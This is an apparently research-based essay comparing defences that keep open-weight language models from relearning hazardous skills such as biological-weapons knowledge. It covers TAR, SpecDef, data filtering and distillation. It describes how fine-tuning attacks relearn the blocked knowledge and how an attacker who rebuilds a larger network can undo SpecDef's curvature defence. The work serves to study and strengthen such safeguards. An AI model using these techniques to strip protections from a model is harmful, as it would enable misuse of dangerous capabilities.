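Longer attacks also require far more extra computation from the defender than from the attacker. TAR makes 750 updates for each weapons-related field and simulates a new attack for every update, so adding one step to the simulated attack requires 750 more gradients, while adding one to the real attack requires only one. TAR's training took about 61,000 gradients per field, and an attacker regained the biology knowledge in 66 steps, though the comparison is rough because batch sizes differ. PATCHER narrows the gap by reusing each simulated attack, but it must still simulate 15.

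The defender must rely on a short simulation having a lasting effect, as it seemed to in MLAC's experiment, which used 16 simulated steps against up to 1,000 real ones. Henderson and colleagues aimed to make misuse harder and never claimed that this would stop everyone. They warned against over-confidence and expected attackers to learn to overcome some techniques.

### What determines the number of steps

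Rosati and colleagues, whose relearning tests produced the figure of 66 steps, also give a theory of resistance in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They treat a defence as a way to control the *convergence rate*, or how quickly training approaches a solution. For training methods that use only gradients, this rate depends mainly on how far the released parameters are from a solution and how sharply the loss curves.

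High curvature slows an attacker because training diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the steepest curvature. In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, that limit was 0.02, so the distance along the flat direction shrank by only about 2% per step and took about 230 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. In this example, raising the steepest curvature slows the attacker much more than increasing the starting distance. If the steepest curvature were 10,000 instead of 100, the attacker would need about 23,000 steps, while doubling the starting distance would add only about 34 steps to the original 230.

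For more general losses, the paper uses two standard results. With $d$ for the distance to a solution, $L$ for the limit on the curvature and $\varepsilon$ for the required precision, the numbers of steps are

$$k_{\text{plain}} = \frac{L^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad k_{\text{accelerated}} = \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

The plain formula applies to ordinary gradient descent on any smooth loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the remaining gradient. The accelerated formula applies to Nesterov's method, which adds a form of momentum, on a bowl-shaped loss, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining excess loss. High curvature slows training much less with acceleration, since making the curvature a million times larger multiplies the accelerated formula's result by only a thousand.

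Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough, so a defender who raises that number hasn't proved that the attacker needs that many. No gradient-only method can improve on Nesterov's rate for the hardest losses of this kind, but a particular harmful task may be much easier.

### Traps, distance and curvature

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down: put the model in a poor local minimum, move it further from good solutions, or increase the curvature.

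They doubt that poor local minima are a practical option. Theoretical work on large networks suggests that high-loss minima are rare and may not always exist. Finding one can be computationally intractable, and training with added noise can escape it.

They reject distance as a defense because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for many tasks, and because methods that push the parameters away by raising the harmful loss have worked badly. In the one-parameter example, moving the starting point also delayed the attacker by only a few steps.

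MLAC and SOPHON both rely on the idea of a trap. For MLAC, Henderson and colleagues describe a local optimum or saddle point that is harder to leave on the harmful task. (At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions.) For SOPHON, Deng and colleagues say they entrap the model in a local optimum that is hard to escape. Their best evidence is a small-batch run in which the protected model had still not learned CIFAR-10 after 20,000 updates.

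That run used Momentum, an optimiser whose steps shrink when the gradient does. Adam, Adadelta and Adagrad rescale small gradients. The protected model eventually recovered to over 75% with Adam and Adadelta. With Adagrad, it averaged 49.8% after 50 passes, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points, so some runs evidently recovered while others hardly moved. This pattern suggests that the protected model is more likely to be in a wide, nearly flat region than at a true minimum, where the average gradient is zero and rescaling it wouldn't help. Noise from small batches might still carry the model out of a minimum, though.

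The doubts about local minima don't rule out traps, because they concern the minima that ordinary training is likely to meet, or the difficulty of finding one in the worst case. A defender who deliberately searches for an unusual starting point may still find a trap, and Pope's network shows that training can reach a point where no gradient gets through. But that network could only output a constant, and nobody has shown that a useful model can have a trap that still works when an attacker resets layers.

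### SpecDef

That leaves curvature, which Rosati and colleagues control with a method called SpecDef (spectral deformation). A weight matrix's *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a large number. Next to each of these layers, it adds another that shrinks the same directions by the same amount.

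A network with two parameters shows why the outputs stay the same:

$$y = b\,a\,x$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the correct output for $x = 1$ is 1. For the loss $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$, the largest curvature is $a^2 + b^2 = 2$, so the largest stable learning rate is 1. If the defender changes $a$ to 1,000 and $b$ to 0.001, every output stays the same because their product is still 1. But the largest curvature rises to about a million, and the largest stable learning rate falls to about 0.000002. At that rate, a parameter elsewhere in the network with curvature 1 would need about 2.3 million steps to move 99% of the way to its optimum.

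In a deep network, the effect also depends on whether the stretched directions line up with those that the neighbouring layers use. The paper proves a lower bound on the largest curvature. This bound grows with the singular value but falls to zero if the directions are perpendicular, so the choice of layer matters. When SpecDef changed a single output matrix in one of Llama's attention blocks, the harmfulness score after an attack was at most 0.06 out of 1. Changing one of the matrices outside the attention blocks in the middle or late layers left the score at about 0.55.

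SpecDef needs no training. Processing ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters took under 15 seconds, and scores on ordinary tests changed by at most one percentage point, even with a multiplier of a billion.

The main attack was the biology relearning test, run on a Llama model from which ELM had already removed the knowledge. With a multiplier of 2,500 or more, all three runs broke down at each of five learning rates, usually within about 20 steps, and average accuracy stayed near or below 30%. In the Stable Diffusion test, 62 of 205 images contained nudity with IMMA, and none did with SpecDef.

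Small multipliers made the attack faster. In an attack with harmful answers at a learning rate of 0.000001, the unmodified Llama took 293 steps to pass the 60% harmfulness limit. With a multiplier of 1,000, average harmfulness reached 67% after about 33 steps, though at least one of the three runs broke down. Higher curvature also means larger gradients, so the attack speeds up as long as it doesn't diverge. At a multiplier of one million, every run broke down at every learning rate.

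Rosati and colleagues count a breakdown as a success for the defence, but a breakdown usually means that the learning rate was too high. Their theory predicts that an attack with a low enough rate would succeed, but very slowly. They did not go below 0.000001 on Llama because many language models hardly learn at lower rates, yet they took 0.0000001 as the smallest useful rate for a smaller model. The Llama experiments therefore show that SpecDef lowers the largest stable rate, but they don't measure how long a stable attack would take.

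Optimisers that estimate curvature did not reliably cancel the effect. Muon, the most successful of the three the researchers tried, reached 62% on the biology questions with a multiplier of 1,000 but broke down in every run at 100,000. The researchers attribute this to SpecDef also making the curvature change faster from place to place, so an estimate of it soon goes out of date.

SpecDef's largest drawback is that it slows training on all data. Fine-tuning the model on medical records involves the same curvature as fine-tuning it on weapons data. SpecDef therefore fails the learnability standard outright, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest that a later method might limit the slowdown to particular data.

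### The impossibility result

The same paper proves that an attacker who knows about this kind of defence can undo it. The argument has two parts.

The first is about where extreme curvature can come from. The proof assumes a network built from weight matrices and activation functions, with inputs of limited size. It also assumes that the activation functions don't magnify differences much and have similarly limited derivatives. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Rosati and colleagues argue that most current networks, including language models, fit the assumptions closely enough.

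The rest of the argument gives the attacker's cost. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. For any whole number $k$, the attacker can build a network with the same outputs, at most about $k$ times as large, whose largest singular value is only

$$M^{1/k}$$

If $M$ is a million, a network twice as large brings the value down to 1,000, and one six times as large brings it down to 10. If the defender squares $M$ to a trillion, the attacker needs a network twelve times as large to reach 10. The defender can raise $M$ enormously, but the network size the attacker needs grows only in proportion to the logarithm of $M$.

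In an experiment on a language model with 360 million parameters, the researchers applied SpecDef to every layer, which roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 then required a further fourfold increase, and undoing a multiplier of one million required about a sixfold increase. In the most demanding case they describe, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attacker with one good graphics card could manage that, but the same proportional increases would be a serious expense for someone attacking a model that already fills many cards.

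The theorem limits each weight matrix separately, but the curvature can depend on the product of several. In the small-model experiment, moderate values in many layers still multiplied into very large gradients, so the attack had to add more layers than when SpecDef had changed only one. The proof therefore shows that the attacker can remove the extreme values, but the evidence that ordinary training then works again comes from the experiments.

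The result also applies only to slowdowns that the defender can make arbitrarily large, so it does not rule out a defence that multiplies every attacker's work by a fixed factor, such as 20.

### Whether the theorem covers the two-level methods

In the main text, Rosati and colleagues say that their result applies to any method that maximises the time needed to learn an unsafe task. That would include most methods that simulate attacks. They are more careful in an appendix, where they write that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class".

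The better evidence is in the appendix, where the researchers examined the weight matrices of models defended with TAR, RepNoise and several methods for removing knowledge. The singular values were almost the same as in the undefended model, and none was above about 15. These defences hadn't raised the curvature in the way SpecDef does, so an attacker had no extreme values to remove.

The researchers suspect that the defences instead make the loss nearly flat in the directions that matter for the harmful task. To test this, they made each defended model's loss moderately steeper without changing its outputs, then repeated the biology attack. The first two columns of results show this test, and the last column gives the number of steps in the earlier attack at a learning rate of 0.00001, without steepening.

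| Model | Before steepening | After steepening | Earlier attack at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 steps | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 57.3% after 510 steps | 23 steps | 30 steps |
| RepNoise | 45.9% after 510 steps | 26 steps | 30 steps |
| GradDiff | 40.9% after 510 steps | 196 steps | 70 steps |
| TAR | 30.2% after 510 steps | 51.0% after 70 steps, with some runs breaking down | 66 steps |

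The results before steepening closely match those of the earlier attack at a learning rate of 0.000001. For every model except GradDiff, steepening the loss had about the same effect as raising the learning rate tenfold. This supports the view that much of the apparent resistance at low rates came from a flat stretch of the loss that small steps cross slowly. The flat stretch doesn't explain all of TAR's effect, because the TAR model still resisted the attack longer than the undefended model, and in some runs the attack damaged the model before it relearned the biology.

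Sophia, a curvature-aware optimiser, gave similar results, taking about 86 steps to bring the TAR model to 62%, compared with 26 for the undefended model. With AdaHessian, another curvature-aware optimiser, every run on the TAR model broke down with accuracy near chance, while the other defended models usually relearned the biology. One defence can evidently combine a flat stretch with some real instability.

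The impossibility theorem therefore covers only a small part of what a two-level objective can do. MLAC's objective rewards a high loss on the blocked task after the simulated attack, however the network reaches it. The network can start further away, start in a flat region of the loss, stop responding to some inputs or break down during training, and none of these requires extreme curvature. The theorem applies even less to self-destruction, because SEAM and CTRAP are meant to change where harmful training leads rather than how long it takes.

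The fact that a theorem doesn't cover a method is no evidence that the method works. The evidence against TAR, RepNoise and CTRAP is that attacks on them succeeded, which doesn't depend on any proof about curvature.

### What a guarantee would have to include

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask what it would take to prove that a released model resists training. They start from a *recovery time*, defined for one fully specified attack $A$:

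$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}\,[L_B(\theta_t)] \le \varepsilon\}$$

The recovery time is the first step at which the expected blocked loss falls to the attacker's target $\varepsilon$. A guarantee is a lower bound on the recovery time that holds for every attack in a stated collection. The collection has to specify the optimiser, the learning rates, which parameters the attacker can train, and any changes the attacker makes to the model before training.

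Those preliminary changes limit many possible guarantees. SpecDef shows that networks with identical outputs can train at very different speeds. A guarantee based only on outputs would have to give all of these networks the same minimum recovery time, so it can't promise more than the recovery time of the fastest.

A blocked skill can return in a single training step. If the weights in a network's final layer are all zero, leaving only a constant, the network gives the same answer to every input, so its output contains no information about the right labels. But the features in the layers below may be intact, and the paper constructs a case in which one gradient step on the final layer restores the skill.

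The researchers also tested the argument on two published 6.9-billion-parameter language models, one of which was trained without most of the hazardous biology text. After 293 training steps on biology questions, that model scored 58.5% on the training questions, and the other scored 68.9%. When the researchers rewrote the first model's parameters before this training, in a way that preserved its outputs, it scored 69.3%.

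The October paper by Rosati and colleagues goes too far in calling the original difference an artefact of how the parameters represented the model. On questions outside the training data, the rewritten model scored 54.0% and the other model 60.0%, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points. Each model had three runs, too few to tell whether a real difference remains given that spread. But the experiment does show that a recovery time measured on the released file can depend heavily on an arbitrary choice, so tests of a block should include attackers who rewrite the model before training it.

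### Accidental and determined misuse

Rosati and colleagues separate *safety*, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from *security*, where somebody is. Their impossibility result applies to security because the attack involves studying the model's weight matrices and rebuilding the model at six times the size. An ordinary user whose training data happen to weaken the model's refusals won't do this.

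Slowing convergence can help such users, but SpecDef would protect them only by preventing them from fine-tuning at all. Methods that simulate attacks suit this case better in principle, because they try to block only some training. The most relevant evidence for them is Booster's good result against a short attack with 2% harmful data. One reason not to rely on such defences is that RepNoise, which doesn't simulate attacks, largely lost its effect after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. A defence for ordinary users should withstand that kind of accident. A developer who wants this protection should test it with realistic harmless data and the training programs that customers use.

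People who want to misuse a model but lack skill or money fall between these cases. A defence that requires several times the memory, or a long search for the right settings, may well stop them from retraining the model themselves, but it won't stop them from using an unblocked copy that a more skilled person has published. One successful attack on an open-weight model can therefore be enough to give everyone access, whereas each attacker has to get past the defence separately when a company serves the model.

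The February paper suggests looking beyond parameter optimisation for protection against determined attackers. It mentions hardware that can prove which software it is running, and functional encryption, which lets a user obtain the result of a permitted computation without seeing the underlying data. Either would take away some of the control users now have over open-weight models, including the freedom to run and retrain them however they like.

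## Deciding between this training and removing the knowledge earlier

Training against simulated attacks usually starts from a model that already has the unwanted skill. A developer can instead try to produce a model that never had it, either by leaving the relevant text out of the pretraining data or by suppressing the skill in a trained model and using that model's outputs to train a new network.

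### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models repeated a little of their training text to match the unfiltered model's total.

The filter has two stages:

1. A text search flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. A language model had drawn up the list from 15,231 research papers that the creators of WMDP had collected as examples of hazardous biology.
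2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and picks out the ones to remove.

The strong filter used only the word list. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from a shorter final part with more scientific text. The weak filter also used the classifier in the final part, which cut the share removed there to 5.0%. Even running both the word list and the classifier on all the data added only 0.83% to the training computation.

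O'Brien and colleagues also had to fix the WMDP biology test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

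| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The filters reduced general ability only slightly. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and may be due to chance. When the answer options were shown together, the filtered models still scored about 10 points above guessing, so they had either kept some relevant knowledge or found other shortcuts.

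### How long the ignorance lasts

The attacker fine-tuned the models on the WMDP collection of hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the parameters and two used LoRA. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted throughout, with more than ten times the resistance of the post-training defences they tested.

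Those defences were versions of *circuit breaking*, which trains small additions to the network so that harmful text produces internal activations unrelated to the original ones. Before fine-tuning, circuit breaking and filtering blocked the knowledge about equally well. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, so the filtered models passed the harmless-data test that TAR and RepNoise had failed.

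The researchers left TAR out because it took a lot of compute, was hard to tune, and had proved weak and damaging in earlier tests. The experiment therefore doesn't directly compare their method with one that simulates fine-tuning. The researchers also describe only one learning rate for the attacks and report the average of the four runs, although TAR's results had depended heavily on the learning rate and the best run.

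The attacker's choice of training data also matters. In the experiment where Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote a filtered model's parameters, fewer than 300 training steps on biology exam questions were enough to reach a score of 54%, though shortcuts in the questions may account for some of that. Even so, a model that resists 10,000 steps on research papers may not resist as many on exam questions.

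Document filtering looks less effective in experiments on smaller models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. At the largest size, the model trained on filtered documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained without the individual medical tokens did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

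Each model was then fine-tuned on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. Models pretrained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens to reach that point as models treated with RMU, a method applied after pretraining, while those pretrained with token filtering needed 13 times as many as the RMU models.

*DETER* used a similar test on models with about a billion parameters. Document filtering resisted the attack for 0.10 million tokens and token filtering for 0.23 million. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 3,000 times the figure for document filtering, but the two attacks had different goals. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and common vocabulary, which helps little with specialist questions.

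*DETER* also adds an active block to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on some of the removed medical documents. These steps don't simulate any attack, but they increased the number of tokens an attacker needs to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

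In a comparison of seven suppression losses on a small model, the plain negated loss gave the best balance between resistance and general ability. It did better than maximum entropy, the reverse of TAR's result. The paper suggests that ordinary pretraining steps keep supporting useful predictions elsewhere, and that a short round of training after pretraining does this much less.

### What filtering can't block

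A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with having the abstract in the prompt. The researchers note that a person who can find the right paper could just read it, so the model may add little.

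Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. The same researchers tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another group, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents, while a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular text. If so, filtering can't give a developer lasting refusals.

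### Teaching a new network

A developer who discovers a problem after pretraining may not want to filter the data and start again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. It is based on *distillation*, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher).

Their opening experiment shows why the student's starting point matters. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text. The outputs matched almost perfectly, yet the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained on the same outputs from random parameters learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

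In practice, the developer has no such ideal teacher. The method therefore suppresses the skill with an ordinary unlearning technique and uses the suppressed model as the teacher. With $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next token $j$ after a text $x$, the student minimises

$$L(\theta_S) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_j p_T(j \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_T(j \mid x)}{p_S(j \mid x)}\right]$$

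The student learns skills from the teacher's predictions on ordinary text. A teacher trained for maximum entropy gives nearly uniform predictions on blocked text, so the student can learn almost nothing from them. The old knowledge remains in the teacher's parameters, which the student never receives.

To save computation, a version called UNDO resets the student only partly:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\beta N$$

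Here $\theta_T$ is the teacher's parameters, $N$ is a set of random parameters, and $\beta$ sets their scale. With $\alpha = 0$ the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from random parameters. A larger $\alpha$ makes the blocked skill harder to relearn, but the student then needs more distillation to recover the wanted skills.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Korean with a 100-million-parameter model and on multiplication and division with a 300-million-parameter model. The attacker had 500 steps and ten learning rates, and they reported the attacker's best result at each point. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data and used 60–80% as much computation as retraining.

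However, this compute estimate counts only training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. Running a model forwards takes about a third as much computation as a full training step, so with a teacher of the same size, distillation takes about 80–107% as much computation as retraining. This saves little or no computation. The remaining advantage is that the developer doesn't have to label the whole dataset.

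The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. Distillation made hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn than unlearning alone did, but the MMLU score fell by about 5 percentage points. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the value used in the main comparison on the small models, the score fell from 55% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The balance between resistance to relearning and general ability was no better than that of rival methods. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of distillation data, 300 million tokens compared with the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. They expect companies with the original data to do better, but haven't shown it.

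### Comparing the options

| | Simulated attacks | Filtering | Unlearning and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for identifying the harm | Release | Start of pretraining | Release |
| Data | Examples of the blocked task | A filter for the whole pretraining set | Examples of the blocked task and a large unlabelled dataset |
| Extra computation | About 61,000 gradients per field for TAR | Under 1% of pretraining | Most or all of a second pretraining run |
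| Effect on wanted skills | Large losses with TAR | Small losses, mainly in neighbouring subjects | About 5 points on MMLU for Gemma-2-2B |
| Evidence of resistance | About 66 steps on exam questions for TAR, in an independent test | 10,000 steps on research papers, in the developers' test | 500 steps on small models, in the developers' test |

The attacks in the last row differed in data, model size and definition of success, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. Filtering has preserved wanted skills best, and the tests with harmless data suggest that it keeps the model from learning the unwanted knowledge, whereas TAR mostly hides it. But filtering takes little extra compute only if the developer is pretraining a model anyway. A developer who builds on another company's open model would have to repeat the pretraining, which took about 15,600 GPU hours for each model in *Deep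 Ignorance*.

Filtering also removes the legitimate uses of a subject. A model that has never read about virology can't help a vaccine researcher, and restoring the knowledge means training or prompting the model with the text the filter removed. If the filter was too broad, correcting it may require another pretraining run. A developer who instead trains the model against simulated attacks still has the original model and can try again.

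### Combining them

Filtering and post-training defences can work together. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* improved their resistance to prompts with examples and to changes in their internal activations, but helped little if at all against fine-tuning.

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor *DETER* tested filtering together with simulated fine-tuning. *DETER* leaves even a comparison with TAR to future work. A filtered model might need more than TAR's 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning, because so few steps may teach it too little for the defender to learn what to block.

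The order of the steps would also matter with distillation. A student copies its teacher's outputs, but resistance to training depends on the teacher's parameters, so a student distilled from a model protected by TAR would probably not inherit the protection. A developer should therefore distil first and then train the student against simulated attacks.

### Use in released models

Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have said that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how they checked the result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives more specific examples from two biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals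 and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Qi and colleagues and *TamperBench* both tested TAR models that were research releases. None of these papers surveys developers' model cards for training against simulated attacks, so they don't show whether any widely used open-weight model was trained this way.

### When each choice is reasonable

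Filtering the training data is the best starting point for a developer who is about to pretrain a model and can identify the dangerous knowledge in advance. It suits harms that depend on specialist facts found in a limited set of documents, but the developer has to accept that the model will also lose some related knowledge.

Distillation makes sense when the model already exists and the developer has the original data and a lot of compute. It is more attractive for a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, since unlearning beforehand adds little extra work. The developer should still check the result at full scale, because the strong results come from very small models.

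Training against simulated attacks is reasonable when the developer can't repeat pretraining, or when the target is a behaviour such as refusal. It is best suited to short or accidental attacks, for example when a company fine-tunes models on customers' data and keeps the parameters itself. On an open-weight model, it can serve as an extra layer of defence if the model keeps its wanted skills and the developer doesn't rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

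Keeping the weights closed is safer if a single successful attacker could do severe harm and tests show that the model would give real help after fine-tuning. However, users sometimes get past a company's screening, and the weights could leak. Filtering is still useful with closed weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could serve a filtered model to everyone and let it consult a database of sensitive material only for trusted users.
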